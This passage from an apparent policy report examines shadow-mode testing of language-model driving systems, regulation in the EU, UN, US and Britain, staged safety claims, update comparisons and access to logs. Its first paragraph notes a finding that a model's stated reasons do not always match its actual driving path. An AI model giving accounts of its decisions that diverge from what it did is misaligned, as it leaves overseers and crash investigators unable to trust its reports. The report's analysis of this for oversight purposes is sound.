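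Two later proposals, both from October and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), are relevant to language models. Japan wants the working group to consider whether end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, need their own requirements. It is concerned that people can't see how such a model decides, may not be able to reproduce what it did, and may struggle to find the cause of a crash. A shadow log with the exact inputs and settings would help people reproduce the model's behaviour. The model's written reasons would be less useful for finding the cause of a crash, since Manalu and colleagues found that a model's stated action doesn't always match its path.

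The European Commission presented indicators that could warn of danger before a crash. On a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. These indicators suit a released system better than a shadow test, because the human driver mostly determines the distance to the vehicle ahead in a shadow test.

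FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but warns against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

### National rules and engineering standards

The Global Technical Regulation becomes national law only when a country adopts it through its own procedures. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country that votes for the regulation is expected to start adopting all or part of it, and must explain in writing if it can't.

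In the United States, NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. Its proposed chapters include the safety case and "Verification and Validation with Advanced Testing Methodologies", which would be a natural place to cover shadow tests. The public can comment until July 2027. California's count of autonomous test miles already excludes shadow miles, as Tesla's reports showed.

In January, China's representative told the UN working party that China's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Shadow-mode tests can provide evidence relevant to that standard, for instance by comparing the model's choice of speed with a careful driver's, but the standard concerns how a vehicle drives.

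Engineering standards are separate from these laws. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, the kind Wang and colleagues look for with silent testing. The EU regulation requires assessors to know its earlier edition. UL 4600, a US standard, covers the safety case for an autonomous product, so a company following it would have to decide which claims its shadow results can support.

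### Are public roads now a laboratory?

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that European rules have made the public part of an experiment that continues after approval. Regulators can't fully verify in a laboratory how an automated vehicle will behave, partly because some behaviour emerges only when the vehicle interacts with people in an open environment. Eriksson finds that the EU regulation responds by limiting where a system may drive, judging the whole system's behaviour in scenarios instead of how each component works, and relying on road tests and monitoring after release. This last response removes the boundary between testing a product and using it. In Eriksson's view, approval never resolves the uncertainty, and both the rules and the technology keep changing after cars are on sale.

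The regulation's text supports much of this reading. Each year the manufacturer must show that the system's record is consistent with the safety level assessed before release, so the original assessment is a prediction tested in ordinary traffic. However, the regulation allows approval tests on public roads only if they pose no risk to other road users, so most of the experiment Eriksson describes begins after approval.

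Shadow testing before release answers part of the objection. If a model fails to respond to cyclists who emerge from behind vans, the company can learn this while a human driver brakes for them. But shadow testing doesn't resolve the uncertainty Eriksson emphasises about how people and the vehicle will affect each other, because nobody on the street reacts to a model that isn't controlling the car. Members of the public also still take part without being asked, though mainly by appearing in recordings.

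A defender of the rules could argue that new human drivers also pass a short test and then learn in traffic. They could also argue that delaying a safer system leads to avoidable deaths, but nobody knows at the time of approval whether the system is safer. Shadow testing can reduce how much has to be learned by letting the system drive in traffic, but it can't replace that experiment.

### Wording the claim at each stage

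Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that engineers have ensured a system meets all its safety constraints. Those constraints can include not driving negligently and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people, so a better average safety record isn't enough. Koopman notes that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department were in the Tenderloin, a poor neighbourhood. A shadow test could show before release whether a model's errors cluster in a particular area, if the fleet drives there often enough.

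Agreeing with human drivers 99% of the time doesn't show that a model is safe, so a safety case shouldn't rely on that figure to claim it is. A careful company could instead release a language-model driver in four stages and make a narrower claim at each. The version number and limits in this table are invented.

| Stage | What a shadow result can justify | What should stop progress | Claim in the safety case |
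|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode with a human driving | Fixing faults and deciding whether to prepare for supervised tests | A failure of the isolation, an unexplained serious error or answers that are too slow | "On these roads, version 3 answered within its time limit in 99.9% of cases, and we have resolved every serious error found in review." |
| Supervised driving | Choosing the first roads and speeds, and briefing safety drivers on known errors | A collision caused by the system, or many more errors than the shadow log predicted | "On these roads below 40 km/h, a trained safety driver can correct the errors we expect from version 3." |
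| Restricted driverless use | Part of the argument that the company has found the area's main hazards | A serious crash, driving outside the permitted area or failing to stop safely after a fault | "In this area, in daylight and below 40 km/h, version 3 poses no unreasonable risk." |
| Wider use | Choosing new areas and finding their local hazards | A safety record worse than the company predicted | "We have tested the ways in which the new area differs from the old one, and the system handles them safely." |

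The evidence for the last two claims has to come mainly from simulation, track tests and road tests in which the system drove. The shadow results support only the part about hazards, and the team should state in the safety case who was driving when it collected them.

Supervised driving also tests the shadow results. If the team predicts from the shadow log that a safety driver would have to correct two errors per 1,000 km, it should expect about ten over 5,000 km. Twelve would be consistent with the prediction, but 30 would mean that the shadow test had missed something, perhaps that the model has difficulty recovering from its own mistakes. The team should find the cause before going further, even if the safety drivers prevented every crash.

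EU law already limits the scale of one stage of deployment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) describes a small-series scheme that allows up to 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. The Commission is lifting this cap first for automated valet parking, where cars may not exceed 30 km/h. The cap reduces the public's exposure, but 1,500 cars each driving 200 km a day would still cover about 110 million km in a year.

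### Testing an update beside the approved version

After release, a company can run a new version silently while the approved version drives. There may be no human driver to compare it with, in which case any disagreement is between two pieces of software. The approved version's driving shapes the new version's inputs and may be closer to how the new version would drive than a human's driving is, but the new version still never has to deal with its own mistakes.

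Suppose the two versions disagree 400 times in 100,000 km. Reviewers judge the new version's decision better in 250 cases, equally good in 120 and worse in 30. The new version is clearly better overall, but the 30 worse decisions matter most. If ten of them involve people in wheelchairs, the company shouldn't release the update, because the gains elsewhere don't make up for a new danger to one group.

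Sharing a processor with the driving software is riskier here than in a human-driven car, because there may be nobody to notice a late reaction. The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to declare automated driving functions installed at production, even disabled ones. Those functions must meet the regulation's requirements "prior to their use in the vehicle", but it isn't clear whether running silently counts as use. A manufacturer should ask the approval authority before installing a silent model in approved cars.

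Updates are also a problem for language models. Under the EU regulation, a component's software identification must change when a new version alters the component's function in a way relevant to the approval. Rewording a prompt can alter the function in this way even if the model stays the same.

The Netherlands proposed in October that regulators audit how companies manage AI, including how they test and monitor changes, instead of re-approving each model update. A shadow-mode comparison of the new and current versions could be one of the required checks. This arrangement would be reasonable if the authority could choose some of the clips and see the cases in which the new version did worse, so that the company wasn't the only judge of its own system.

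A silent version can also expose a fault in the approved one, for example by planning to brake for a pedestrian the approved version missed. If the manufacturer changes the software to deal with a newly identified and significant safety problem, the EU regulation requires it to report the scenario within a month. A silent test can therefore lead to a report, even though the manufacturer doesn't have to report the silent version's own errors.

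### Who should see the logs?

Under the EU regulation, shadow results used to support an approval would belong with the manufacturer's confidential analysis. The authority can inspect it, for instance at the manufacturer's offices, and the manufacturer must keep it for ten years after production ends. The provisions don't give independent researchers or crash victims access. In-service reports go to national authorities and the Commission, and the reporting rules don't provide for publication.

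One reason to widen access to the logs is that a company can easily choose a threshold that makes its system look good, or review only convenient clips. The authority may not notice, because it only spot-checks the safety argument. Logs could also matter after a crash. If a driverless car hits a cyclist, and a shadow log from the previous year contains 40 clips of the same error, the victim has a strong interest in knowing that the company had evidence of the fault.

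Companies can object that publishing street video would invade people's privacy. Logs may also reveal a company's triggers, prompts and model weaknesses. Competitors could train their own models on the outputs, and attackers could search for scenes that confuse the system. A company that had to publish every silent error might also record fewer of them.

These are good reasons to keep raw logs off the internet, but they don't justify withholding basic figures such as distances and error counts. Following the model of the EU's on-site inspections, an authority could let accredited researchers review a random sample of clips in a secure room. It could also set a minimum amount of random recording so that companies gain nothing by logging less.

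The carmaker itself may not have the full record. Britain and its vehicle certification agency have proposed studying whether suppliers could get separate approval for an automated driving system, and they list withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. A carmaker that rents a language model from another company could face both problems. Before the first shadow drive, it should have a contract that guarantees access to the model's version history, settings and complete outputs.
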